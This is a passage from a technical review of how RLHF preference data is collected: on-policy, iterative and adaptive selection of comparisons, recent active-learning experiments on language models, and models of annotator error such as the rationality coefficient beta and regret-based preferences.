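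They proposed collecting a batch of labels, training on it, and then collecting another batch on the improved model's outputs. They added that existing methods for choosing informative batches would still apply, so their reasons for abandoning the continuous loop did not justify choosing questions at random.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began sending labelers comparisons in large batches. They retrained on everything collected so far and eventually released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77 percent of pairs, about as often as researchers agreed with each other. This can't be credited to batches alone, because the team also gave labelers detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. OpenAI later collected comparisons in bulk for InstructGPT, and Anthropic's early work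 on Claude also went through several stages of RLHF.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes the largest of these efforts. Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and switched to better models to write the answers as those models became available. The share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal rose sharply, because both answers were now often good. If 55 percent of annotators prefer the better answer, a single label is wrong 45 percent of the time. Meta was therefore paying for more and more labels that each gave little information about which answer was better.

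### Current answers, repeated rounds and chosen questions

Descriptions of data collection often conflate three practices. Collecting *on-policy* means comparing answers from the model being trained. Collecting *iteratively* means gathering labels in several rounds, with training in between. Collecting *adaptively* means choosing the comparisons whose labels are expected to be most informative.

A laboratory could use any one of these methods without the others. It could compare answers from its current model just once, or buy weekly batches of comparisons between other companies' chatbots. It could also rank pairs of answers from a fixed public collection by disagreement and have people compare only the top thousand.

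| System | Source of the answers | Timing of the labels | Choice of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Current agent | Throughout training | Disagreement among three predictors |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Current model | Throughout training | Random samples |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Current and earlier models, plus human summaries | Large batches | Samples from several sources |
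| *Llama 2* | Newer models over time | 14 weekly batches | No selection by expected information reported |

Laboratories still collect data on-policy and iteratively, but more loosely than in 2017. Lambert explains that language-model developers call data on-policy if it comes from the current family of models, whereas in reinforcement learning the term refers to data from the very latest version. He considers on-policy data especially important for RLHF because models write in different ways and a reward model works better on the kind of text it learned from. Adaptive collection does not appear in published large-scale training, so it counts as dropped, though a laboratory could easily keep a selection method secret.

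### Do the usual reasons explain it?

Annotators' time is one obstacle to choosing each question in light of the last answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds over a typical comparison, so a program that waited for each answer would have had to update itself within seconds or leave them idle. Their program did not wait for each answer, but the server still sometimes ran out of clips, and contractors had to wait a minute and refresh the page. Ziegler and colleagues kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labelers, so people often answered questions that the program had generated before it received the latest labels.

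The market for annotators adds longer delays. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as six weeks long, with weekly deliveries. Buyers spend the first weeks adjusting the instructions and discard more of the early data than the later data. They hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Vendors plan their workforce weeks or months ahead, so a buyer must reserve people who can judge mathematics or code well in advance. A team that falls behind can't always postpone delivery, and may have to keep buying comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts.

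This is good evidence against asking one question at a time, but much weaker evidence against choosing questions in general. A six-week contract with weekly deliveries gives the buyer several chances to choose the pairs for the next batch, and the vendor's schedule fixes who works when, but not what they read. Choosing in batches is harder, though. If a reward model's predictions are least certain for sonnets, the thousand pairs with the most disagreement might all be sonnets, even though the first fifty labels would have been enough to resolve the uncertainty. A good method therefore has to choose varied pairs, and the techniques that Ziegler and colleagues pointed to were designed for batches.

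A second explanation is that large networks estimate their own uncertainty poorly. *Action*, a chapter of Stanford's textbook on preference learning, describes this danger for a related method called Thompson sampling, which draws one plausible set of preferences based on the program's current estimates and acts as if it were true. An overconfident program draws nearly the same set every time and stops exploring too early, while an underconfident one keeps trying poor options. The same problem would affect any rule that picks questions by uncertainty. The 2017 experiments fit this explanation, but they used only three predictors, all tiny, with two layers of 64 units each for the robots. They can't show how well a reward model built from a large language model estimates its own uncertainty, which later experiments on language models test more directly. The extra computation is a more certain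 obstacle. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, the reward model was as large as the language model it trained, so an ensemble of three would have meant three networks of up to 6.7 billion parameters each.

One argument for collecting comparisons in bulk is that a broad sample can be reused for the next reward model, while labels chosen to fill gaps in the current one may suit the next one poorly. Laboratories did want to reuse their labels. Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues retrained on everything they had collected because human labels were expensive, although Christiano and colleagues had trained on only the latest 3,000 labels for Atari. Lambert warns, however, that preference data goes stale if a team can't put it straight into training. If labels lose much of their value when the model changes, reuse is a weak reason to collect a broad sample. None of this work measured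 how well selected labels transfer to a new model, so the reuse argument is plausible but untested.

The simplest economic reason is that AI labels are cheap. In Boutilier's terms, as the cost of a question approaches zero, almost any question with some value is worth asking. Choosing questions also takes computation. With the 2017 settings, three predictors score both clips in ten candidate pairs, so each question asked requires 60 scores. A language model acting as judge could label all ten pairs in ten readings, giving the developer ten labels instead of one. Selection becomes the better option again if the judge costs far more to run than a reward model, for instance because it reasons at length before answering. Lambert reports that many new teams skip human data and use AI feedback or an existing reward model, though the balance between human and AI labels in leading models is unknown.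 AI labels came too late to explain why OpenAI stopped choosing questions in 2019.

Collecting comparisons from the current model also achieves part of what adaptive elicitation was meant to achieve. Boutilier observed that a person's utility for an outcome has no bearing on the decision if that outcome can't happen. Likewise, a comparison of two answers that the chatbot never writes has almost no value, and sampling from the current model excludes such pairs without any calculation. The endless rallies in Pong show how much it can matter to sample from the current model. But among the answers the model does write, random sampling doesn't favor pairs that would expose an error in the reward model over pairs that would only confirm what it has already learned.

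## Does choosing the questions adaptively work on language models?

Researchers have recently returned to choosing comparisons by how much the answers should reveal, and their results conflict. The largest gain, a more than tenfold reduction in the labels needed, came from an experiment with a simulated annotator. In several other experiments, choosing comparisons at random worked about as well.

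In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues found that a program needed far fewer questions when it chose them itself. Their best program used double Thompson sampling. It drew two plausible sets of preferences from its current estimates, found the best answer under each, and asked which answer was better. Only the reward model learned from the replies, and the language model stayed fixed. Asghari and colleagues then trained both models in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the Google DeepMind experiment whose simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

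### Google DeepMind's experiment

The language model was a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters. It trained on up to 200,000 prompts from an internal collection that Google routinely uses for this stage of training. The prompts covered writing, coding, science and other topics, and each produced one comparison. Asghari and colleagues tested four ways of collecting and using the labels.

| Version | Source of the answers | When the models update | Pair sent to the annotator |
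|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels are in | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained model | Every 25,600 labels, from scratch | Random |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Random two of sixteen answers |
| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 labels | The two of sixteen with the most uncertain outcome |

The last version needs a measure of uncertainty. Training many reward models that agree on the labels seen so far but can differ elsewhere would provide one, but it would take far too much computation at this size. Asghari and colleagues instead kept one large network, which turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, and attached 100 pairs of small networks, called heads. In each pair, one network keeps its random starting weights and the other learns from the labels. Both outputs count toward the pair's score for an answer.

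On answers like those already judged, the trained network learns to offset the random one, so the 100 scores become similar. On unfamiliar answers it has not learned to do this, so the scores differ. The heads add well under 5 percent to the model's parameters.

For each prompt, the language model writes sixteen answers, which form 120 pairs. Each head gives a probability that the first answer in a pair would be preferred, and the program sends the annotator the pair for which those probabilities vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

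Christiano and colleagues chose Atari clips in nearly the same way in 2017. Asghari and colleagues cite neither that paper nor the older work on preference elicitation, but they cite a 2009 survey of active learning, so the idea may have reached them through that wider field.

After each batch of labels, the reward model updates and the language model trains on pairs of answers. The signal for answer Y, compared with answer Y′, is

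**signal = P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε**

where the reward model supplies the probability and ε is a small positive number. A positive signal makes the model more likely to write the answer, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the reward model gives Y an 80 percent chance of winning. Without ε, Y gets +0.30 and Y′ gets −0.30. With ε at 0.05 (an invented value), they get +0.35 and −0.25, and two equally good answers get +0.05 each.

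Asghari and colleagues call ε an "affirmative nudge". Models trained with earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results than the nudge. The nudge probably works because it favors answers the model already writes. A negative signal makes an answer less probable without specifying what should replace it, so many such signals can shift probability toward text nobody would choose.

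The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the win rate that the offline version reached with 200,000. The studies that Asghari and colleagues review report reducing the number of labels by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts. The studies used different models and baselines, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

### Online training, selection and the thousandfold projection

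The tenfold gain comes from both training online, instead of after all the labels have arrived, and choosing informative pairs. Online training with random pairs did much better than offline training, and choosing the pairs improved results further. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as "enormous", but they give a multiple only for the two combined, so the tenfold figure can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone.

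The online versions also do more training per label. For every 64 labels, the language model learns from 512 ordered pairs of answers, and three quarters of these pair an answer that the reward model scored near the top of the sixteen with one it scored near the bottom. The offline version learns from 128 randomly sampled ordered pairs per step and doesn't use the nudge. These differences require more computation but no more labels, so a developer could try some of them without changing how annotators work.

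The projected gain of 1,000 times at one million labels rests on a curve that Asghari and colleagues fitted to each version's win rate w after n labels:

**w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)**

The win rate is 50 percent at n = a and approaches 100 percent as labels accumulate, faster for a larger b. If both versions follow such curves, the gain grows as a power of n. A gain of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed version. If b were 2 times as large, the projected gain at a million labels would be 500, and if it were 2.4 times as large, the gain would be about 2,400.

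The projection also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts, and assumes that offline training keeps improving throughout. Asghari and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which much more preference data brought only insignificant gains. If offline training levels off, no number of labels would let it catch up, and a ratio of label counts would be meaningless. The thousandfold gain is therefore a guess about the shape of two curves, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured.

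### Uncertain pairs or clear contrasts?

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared rules for choosing which two answers to have judged. For each prompt, 30 open models wrote an answer. An ensemble of small heads estimated each answer's score and its uncertainty, each rule picked two answers, and a large language model judged them in place of a person. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset with DPO, and separately trained an ordinary reward model. The table gives improvements over the untrained versions, which scored 0.506 on average across four benchmarks and 0.290 on a test of reward models.

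| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Small Qwen model against large one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

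Choosing the most uncertain pair produced worse DPO models than choosing a random pair. It seemed slightly better for reward models, but the difference was 0.019, and Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 on that test as noise. Double Thompson sampling did worse than random choice on both measures because it often compared two strong answers. The two rules that worked favor pairs with a large difference in quality. One of them, reversed Thompson sampling, draws one plausible set of scores and takes the best answer, then draws another set and takes the worst. With these two rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced better DPO models than 60,000 random ones, at least a sixfold reduction. The reduction was smaller for reward models.

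DPO trains the language model on the labeled pair itself, so the model learns more from a clear contrast than from a close call. A decision analyst would find this odd, because asking about a pair reveals little if the program can already predict that one answer is much better. A reward model uses each label only to adjust its scores, so uncertainty can matter more there. The DeepMind method collects labels for uncertain pairs and trains the language model mostly on pairs with a large gap in scores.

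The method in the last row of the table needs no annotator. It pairs an answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter version and assumes that the larger model's answer is better. This method had the best DPO result in the table but a poor result for reward models, and it did much worse with two alternatives to DPO. According to Melikidze and colleagues, developers have successfully used this kind of pairing to train two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3.

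Another group looks for close calls. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, want a reward model that identifies the better answer in every pair. Standard methods from the statistics of experimental design ask about pairs with wide margins of error. One active version of DPO, published by Kveton and colleagues in 2025, uses such a design. Zhao and Jun's rule instead chooses the pair with the largest value of

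**margin of error − |estimated score gap|**

Suppose the estimated gap is 2.0 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.3 ± 0.8 for another. The first gap is more uncertain, but it lies between 0.5 and 3.5, so the better answer is already known. The second lies between −0.5 and 1.1, so either answer could be better. The rule scores the first pair −0.5 and the second 0.5, so it selects the second.

In an idealized case with d unrelated kinds of pair, one of which has a small true gap ε, the older design needs roughly d/ε² labels and the new rule roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 kinds and a gap of 0.1, that is about 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The older design needs more because it keeps collecting labels for pairs whose answers are already clear.

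On human labels from Anthropic's public dataset, the rule led to more accurate predictions of the preferred answer than five alternatives, including random choice. The test trained only a simple scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. Zhao and Jun also used the scores to choose the best of eight answers from another model, and the results again favored their rule, though some confidence intervals included zero. Their tests leave open how much a better reward model improves the language model trained on it. Some of their saving may matter little, because mistaking which of two nearly equal answers is better barely affects the user.

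### Where random choice held up

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests adaptive selection in online DPO, where the model being trained generates the answers to be compared. It reports "little to no benefit over random sampling" on two public datasets with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper suggests that a current model's own answers already form a rich pool of comparisons and that the model learned in pretraining much of what the labels would add. It tests only one selection strategy, which picks uncertain prompts and then filters pairs by the difference in their scores.

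The result does not necessarily contradict DeepMind's. Asghari and colleagues also updated the language model online without a reward model, which worked better than offline training but much worse than their main method. Selecting questions adaptively may help mainly when a separate reward model can learn from the labels and then score many answers that nobody has judged. No experiment has tested this explanation directly by running both kinds of selection in one setup.

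Results from related tasks tend to suggest that choosing examples adaptively doesn't help. Earlier studies found that active learning doesn't beat random sampling on text-generation tasks with 100 to 500 examples. Following up on those findings, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, found that neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the chosen examples correlated with later performance. The order of the examples and their interaction with the pretraining data mattered more. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, attributes the limited use of active learning in practice to unreliable gains. It also cites work in which ChatGPT labeled text more accurately than crowd workers at about a thirtieth of the cost. Where that holds, replacing human annotators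 with a model saves more money than asking them a tenth as many questions.

### The limits of a simulated annotator

Asghari and colleagues needed a simulator because comparing four versions on up to 200,000 prompts with real people would have taken hundreds of thousands of judgments. But the simulator's errors follow the same model the learner uses, so they depend only on the gap between the two answers' scores, however hard the answers are to compare.

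People might make more mistakes on the comparisons the program selects. One of DeepMind's informative pairs consists of two long explanations of why the US government restricted gold ownership in 1933, based on a news article that the annotator would have to read. If people chose the better answer 73 percent of the time on random pairs but only 60 percent on selected ones, detecting which answer they prefer would take roughly six times as many labels, and most of a tenfold saving would disappear. If they also took twice as long over each selected pair, the remaining saving in hours would halve. These figures are hypothetical, but a simulator can't show whether they are too pessimistic.

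The simulator also behaves like one annotator with fixed tastes. It doesn't tire, change its standards over time or respond to persuasion. Persuasion matters for one of DeepMind's own proposals, in which an AI would frame the comparison to get more informative feedback, for example by giving reasons for a person to check. Those reasons could change the preference they are meant to reveal.

Real labels come from many people whose reliability and expertise vary, so Liu and colleagues, in their survey for statisticians, describe methods that choose the annotator as well as the comparison. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods on control tasks, such as steering through a maze. In most tasks, its own active method did as well as the others or better. On crowd-sourced human preferences, however, none of the methods did better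 with chosen questions than with random ones. The paper suggests that the crowd's preferences may have formed several distinct groups, which methods built for one annotator may not capture. The experiment is small and doesn't involve language models.

Those labels, like the ones Zhao and Jun used, existed before the program chose any questions. Tests on existing labels include people's real disagreements and mistakes but can't show how annotators respond to a long run of selected questions. Melikidze and colleagues list an interface for human annotation as future work. Asghari and colleagues report no trial with live annotators and no use of their method in training a released model, so the verdict for adaptive elicitation is still "dropped".

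The schedule would be another obstacle. With updates after every 64 labels, collecting 20,000 labels takes 313 rounds. That would take about 26 hours if 64 people worked at once and spent five minutes on each comparison, but six years if labels were delivered weekly. None of DeepMind's four versions chooses informative pairs for a weekly batch. The periodic version collects labels in large batches, but it picks pairs at random, and its first batch is larger than 20,000 labels.

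Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose informative comparisons in batches so that several annotators can answer in parallel. Their method needs few comparisons, and they prove guarantees for it in general reinforcement learning, assuming Bradley–Terry choices and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

### Choosing which answers to check

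Choosing questions adaptively may be easier when training on verifiable rewards, where someone must supply the correct answer to each math problem or the tests for each program. Without these, a model can treat its own most common answer as correct, but it then reinforces its mistakes and eventually gets worse. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) select some of the problems and obtain correct answers only for those.

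One approach measures a label's value by how far it would change training. Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. The training method rewards correct answers and rescales the eight rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the truth is 12, the majority is right and the label changes nothing. If the truth is 15, the rescaled rewards move by a total distance of 5.3. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward is zero and the distance is only 2.8. A label is therefore most useful when the majority is wrong but some answers are right.

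The program can't calculate this distance before it has the label, so two small classifiers predict it from features such as the spread and length of the answers. The method trains on the majority answers that look most reliable, requests labels for the problems with the largest predicted distance and discards the rest. With labels for 20 percent of the problems, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 43.6 percent on six math benchmarks. It scored 44.6 with every label, 35.5 with a random 20 percent, and 36.9 when the program requested labels for the problems with the most varied answers.

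Part of the lead comes from discarding doubtful problems. The random method kept training on wrong majority answers, and it did better when Wang and colleagues removed all the problems without labels. But when the new method chose problems to label at random, its score fell, so selection contributed too. The dataset already contained every answer, and the researchers withheld most of them. This is a milder simplification than using a simulated annotator, because the correct answer to a math problem doesn't depend on who supplies it.

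## What happened to explicit models of human error?

A simulated annotator makes only the mistakes its designers program. Real annotators get tired, misread answers and trust confident prose, and researchers have long tried to write such mistakes into their models. Their usual tool is a single number, the rationality coefficient β, which describes how reliably a person picks the better option. For two answers, it multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula:

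**P(A preferred to B) = σ( β · (r_A − r_B) )**

If option A's value is 1 higher than option B's, an annotator with β = 2 picks A 88 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent at β = 1 and 62 percent at β = 0.5. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and the error rate approaches zero as β grows. With more than two options, the probability of choosing each one is proportional to e^(β · value). Researchers call this model Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in statistical mechanics.

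The coefficient also determines how much one label should move a reward model. Suppose the model scores A one point above B and the annotator picks B. The gradient that narrows the gap is 1.76 if her β is 2 and 0.31 if it is 0.5, because a reliable annotator rarely picks the worse answer.

### Richer models of the person

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) used Boltzmann rationality to interpret many kinds of behavior, including some that nobody intends as feedback. The analyst needs a list of the options a person had and a rule that translates each option into something the robot does. For example, someone who switches a robot off could have left it running. Switching it off corresponds to the robot's path up to that moment, followed by standing still, and leaving it on corresponds to the path it was about to take, so the robot can treat the choice as a comparison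 of two paths. By the same reasoning, a user who stops a chatbot halfway through an answer would be taken to prefer the partial answer to the full one. But the analyst has to guess the options, and the inference fails if the user stopped for an unrelated reason, such as having to catch a bus.

Jeon and colleagues also justify the exponential formula by considering a person whose choices fall short of the best option by a fixed amount on average. Of all the choice distributions that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, so using it assumes the least about the person beyond that shortfall. A larger shortfall means a smaller β. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) still uses this framework for six kinds of feedback, including ratings, corrections and demonstrations.

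Different kinds of feedback probably need different values of β, since demonstrating a task can be much harder than judging two attempts at it. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether the value matters, using simulated people in small grid worlds. They gave each simulated person four known reward functions, collected five responses to each, and fitted β to the results. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the fitted β gave much better results than the default of 1 and nearly matched the true value. They report that fitting β also helped in a user study, even though people's errors did not follow the formula.

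Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. Suppose a person slips and picks an option that is worse by 2 under her true values. A program that assumes β = 0.5 calculates a 27 percent chance of that choice given those values, so they remain plausible. If it assumes β = 3, the chance is 0.25 percent, and a single slip nearly rules out her true values.

Other researchers let β depend on the annotator or the query. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) describe a 2022 model by Daniels-Koch and Freedman in which β depends on the query and can differ between people. The model could then treat a physician as reliable on drug interactions and unreliable on contract law. In their survey for statisticians, Liu and colleagues list several such models and connect them to random-effects models, a standard way to describe variation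 between people.

Christiano and colleagues used a different correction for their Atari and robotics experiments. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time, which changes the formula to

**P(A preferred to B) = 0.9 · σ(r_A − r_B) + 0.05**

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because they make some errors, such as pressing the wrong key, however large the difference between two options. The standard logistic formula predicts almost no errors when the difference is large. The paper's assumption also limits how much any one label can change the reward predictor. If the predictor scores A 5 points above B and a person picks B, the gradient that narrows the gap has a size of 0.99 under the standard formula but only 0.11 when random errors are included. This protects the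 predictor from slips, but it also slows correction when the predictor is confidently wrong.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues questioned whether people compare clips by the total reward in each, as the 2017 system assumes. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding toward a wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car that was about to crash but escapes with a scrape. The first clip contains no penalty and the second contains a small one, so the total favors the first, but most people would favor the second.

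Knox and colleagues replace the sum with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible driving:

**regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)**

The value of a position is the total reward the best possible driver would collect from there on. With invented numbers, the first car starts at a position worth 0, collects nothing and ends at one worth −100, so its regret is 100. The second starts at a position worth −1, because it can do no better than a scrape, loses 1 in the scrape and ends at a position worth 0, so its regret is 0. In grid-world tests with human judgments, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum of rewards did, and the policies learned from it were closer to what people wanted.

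For most chatbot data, however, the regret model is equivalent to the ordinary one. Knox and colleagues point out that this happens when both sequences start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance events. Two complete answers to one prompt meet all these conditions. The two models could differ for AI agents whose work is judged partway through.

### Bias or preference?

Randomness is a poor description of many human mistakes. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. A program that assumes random error can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who never cared much about the deadline. People tend to underestimate how long tasks take, and a program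 that modeled this tendency could correct for it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't separate such biases from a person's values. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents her values, plus a planner, which turns those values into actions. Any behavior is compatible with any reward function, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior.

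An annotator who always picks the longer answer may like long answers, may want accurate answers and mistake length for a sign of accuracy, or may hate long answers and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same labels, so collecting more labels won't show which one is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last account, absurd as it sounds. A realistic account of a person has to describe both her values and her biases, so it is longer than one in which she values nothing and follows a fixed rule, or values exactly what she does and never errs. Reversing both the values and the planner in the realistic account adds almost nothing to its length. This argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for writing descriptions, so it is less rigorous than the proof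 about behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst must add assumptions about what people value or how they reason, which observation can't supply. A positive β is one such assumption, since it implies that people pick the better option more often than not.

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that rule out absurd explanations of a person's behavior. In one experiment they gave the program the person's rewards for some tasks, and in the other they assumed that she was close to optimal. In both, they also assumed that she planned the same way across similar tasks. A neural network learned how she planned, and the program then inferred the unknown rewards from her behavior. Learning her biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this hurt performance far more than learning the biases helped.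 The networks were small and the result is from 2019, so a modern model might do better.

A known bias can even make someone's preferences easier to infer. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan give an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person avoids the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell her preference from her path. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she likes more.

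### Why language-model training sets β to 1

Knox and colleagues list the main early papers on training language models from human comparisons, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. All of them use the plain logistic formula, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 for everyone. Judging by published work, large-scale training has dropped both the estimated β and the assumption that 10 percent of answers are random.

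Developers don't estimate β mainly because they can't separate it from the scale of the rewards. As Pitis explains, annotators' choices reveal only the product of the two. An annotator with β = 2 who sees a reward gap of 0.5 behaves exactly like one with β = 1 who sees a gap of 1. If every annotator has β = 2, a reward model that assumes β = 1 learns gaps twice as large as the true ones. The developer can then get the same trained chatbot by doubling τ, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers tune τ anyway, so estimating β as well would gain them nothing.

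Figures from InstructGPT show why the reward gap between two answers and β can't be estimated separately from labels alone. Its labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. If all pairs were equally hard and the labelers erred independently, each would have picked the better answer about 84 percent of the time. That rate fits a gap of 1.6 with β = 1, a gap of 0.8 with β = 2, or any other values with the same product.

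Kaufmann and colleagues note that estimating β requires tasks with a known reward. Ghosal and colleagues could supply one in a grid world, but poetry has no known reward. Developers can still measure reliability on questions that have correct answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time. But an annotator who is reliable on arithmetic may not be reliable on poetry.

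Developers can also reduce error more simply, by having several people label each comparison. If each annotator picks the better answer 73 percent of the time, the majority of three independent annotators picks it 82 percent of the time, and the majority of five 87 percent. OpenAI screened its InstructGPT labelers, partly by how well they agreed with its researchers. Discarding low-confidence labels seems less useful. Stiennon and colleagues found that it generally did not improve the reward model, which Kaufmann and colleagues take as a sign that the quantity of labels matters more than their quality.

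*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) combines the two approaches. It estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers the most likely correct label for each pair, and uses both to find the preferences worth training on. It criticizes DPO for giving a pair on which annotators disagree sharply the same weight as a unanimous one.

Majority voting corrects only errors that annotators make independently. If 60 percent of annotators fall for the same misleading answer, a majority vote among five of them picks it 68 percent of the time. Screening out careless annotators also has limits, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that even typical annotators score similar prompts inconsistently.

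### When a fixed value does harm

The algebraic defense of β = 1 assumes that everyone is equally reliable on everything. Suppose annotators have β = 2 on cooking questions and β = 0.5 on tax law, and that the better answer's true reward is higher by 1 in both. They pick the better answer 88 percent of the time for cooking and 62 percent for tax law. A reward model trained with β = 1 learns a gap of 2 for cooking and 0.5 for tax law, although the true gaps are equal.

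If the starting model writes both answers equally often and τ is 1, the trained chatbot gives the better answer 88 percent of the time on cooking and 62 percent on tax, the same rates at which its annotators chose it. No single τ suits both topics, because lowering it to 0.25 raises the tax figure to 88 percent but also raises the cooking figure above 99.9 percent, which leaves little protection if some cooking scores are wrong.

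It makes sense for a chatbot to be more cautious where its annotators are unreliable if labels are scarce. But with a thousand labels on a pair, a 62 percent majority leaves no real doubt about which answer annotators favor. The small learned gap between the two answers then reflects how hard the comparison was for them, and a user with a tax question still wants the better answer.

Differences between annotators distort the scores in another way. Suppose half the annotators have β = 3, half have β = 0.3, and all share the same values. If the true gap between two answers is 1, 76 percent of the labels favor the better answer, and the reward model learns a gap of 1.17. If the true gap is 3, 86 percent of the labels favor the better answer, and the model learns a gap of 1.78. The true gap is three times as large, but the learned gap is only about 1.5 times as large. The answers stay in the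 right order, but changing τ can't restore the proportions.

Treating the two groups alike also wastes labels. In this example, when two answers are nearly equal, one label from a careful annotator carries as much information about the gap between them as 100 labels from a careless one.

In both examples, people still pick the better answer more often than not. When most people share a bias toward the worse answer, a positive β has the wrong sign, and the reward model learns to prefer that answer.

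### Weighting each comparison by its likely bias

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) addresses shared biases by giving every comparison its own β. One of its examples is the Linda problem, which describes a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

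Another language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects such a bias. The program then sets

**β = σ( k · (θ − D) )**

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With invented values of k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.8 gets β = 0.05. Because D depends on the chosen answer as well as the question, an annotator who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps her full weight.

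Suppose three labels favor the biased answer and one favors the correct answer. With β = 1 for all four, the reward model scores the biased answer higher by log 3, or about 1.10. Any other positive value shared by all four labels would change the size of the gap but not which answer scores higher. With β = 0.05 for the three labels favoring the biased answer and 0.95 for the other, the reward model scores the correct answer higher by about 2.5.

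Horter and colleagues tested this on about 29,000 questions designed to trigger known biases, each with one biased and one unbiased answer. They simulated annotators who favored the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on the labels, and then trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, on the reward model's scores. The finished model gave the unbiased answer 67.6 percent of the time, up from 42.4 percent before training. Models trained with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or drawn at random, gave it about 1.7 percent of the time. The method reached 82.7 percent with equal numbers of biased and unbiased labels, and 53.5 percent with five biased labels for every unbiased one.

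The gains depended on the judge's accuracy. On each of the 21 types of bias where the judge was more than 85 percent accurate, the method beat ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points. On the four types where the judge was less than 55 percent accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. On a second dataset, the method beat the untrained model by 8.3 points, but with only 21 test questions the difference was not statistically significant.

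The judge also needed outside information. The researchers used 20 annotated examples of each type of bias to find the types that the judge systematically scored backward, and reversed its scores for those types. They chose k and θ using questions with known unbiased answers. Armstrong and Mindermann say behavior can't provide this kind of information, so the experiment is consistent with their theorem.

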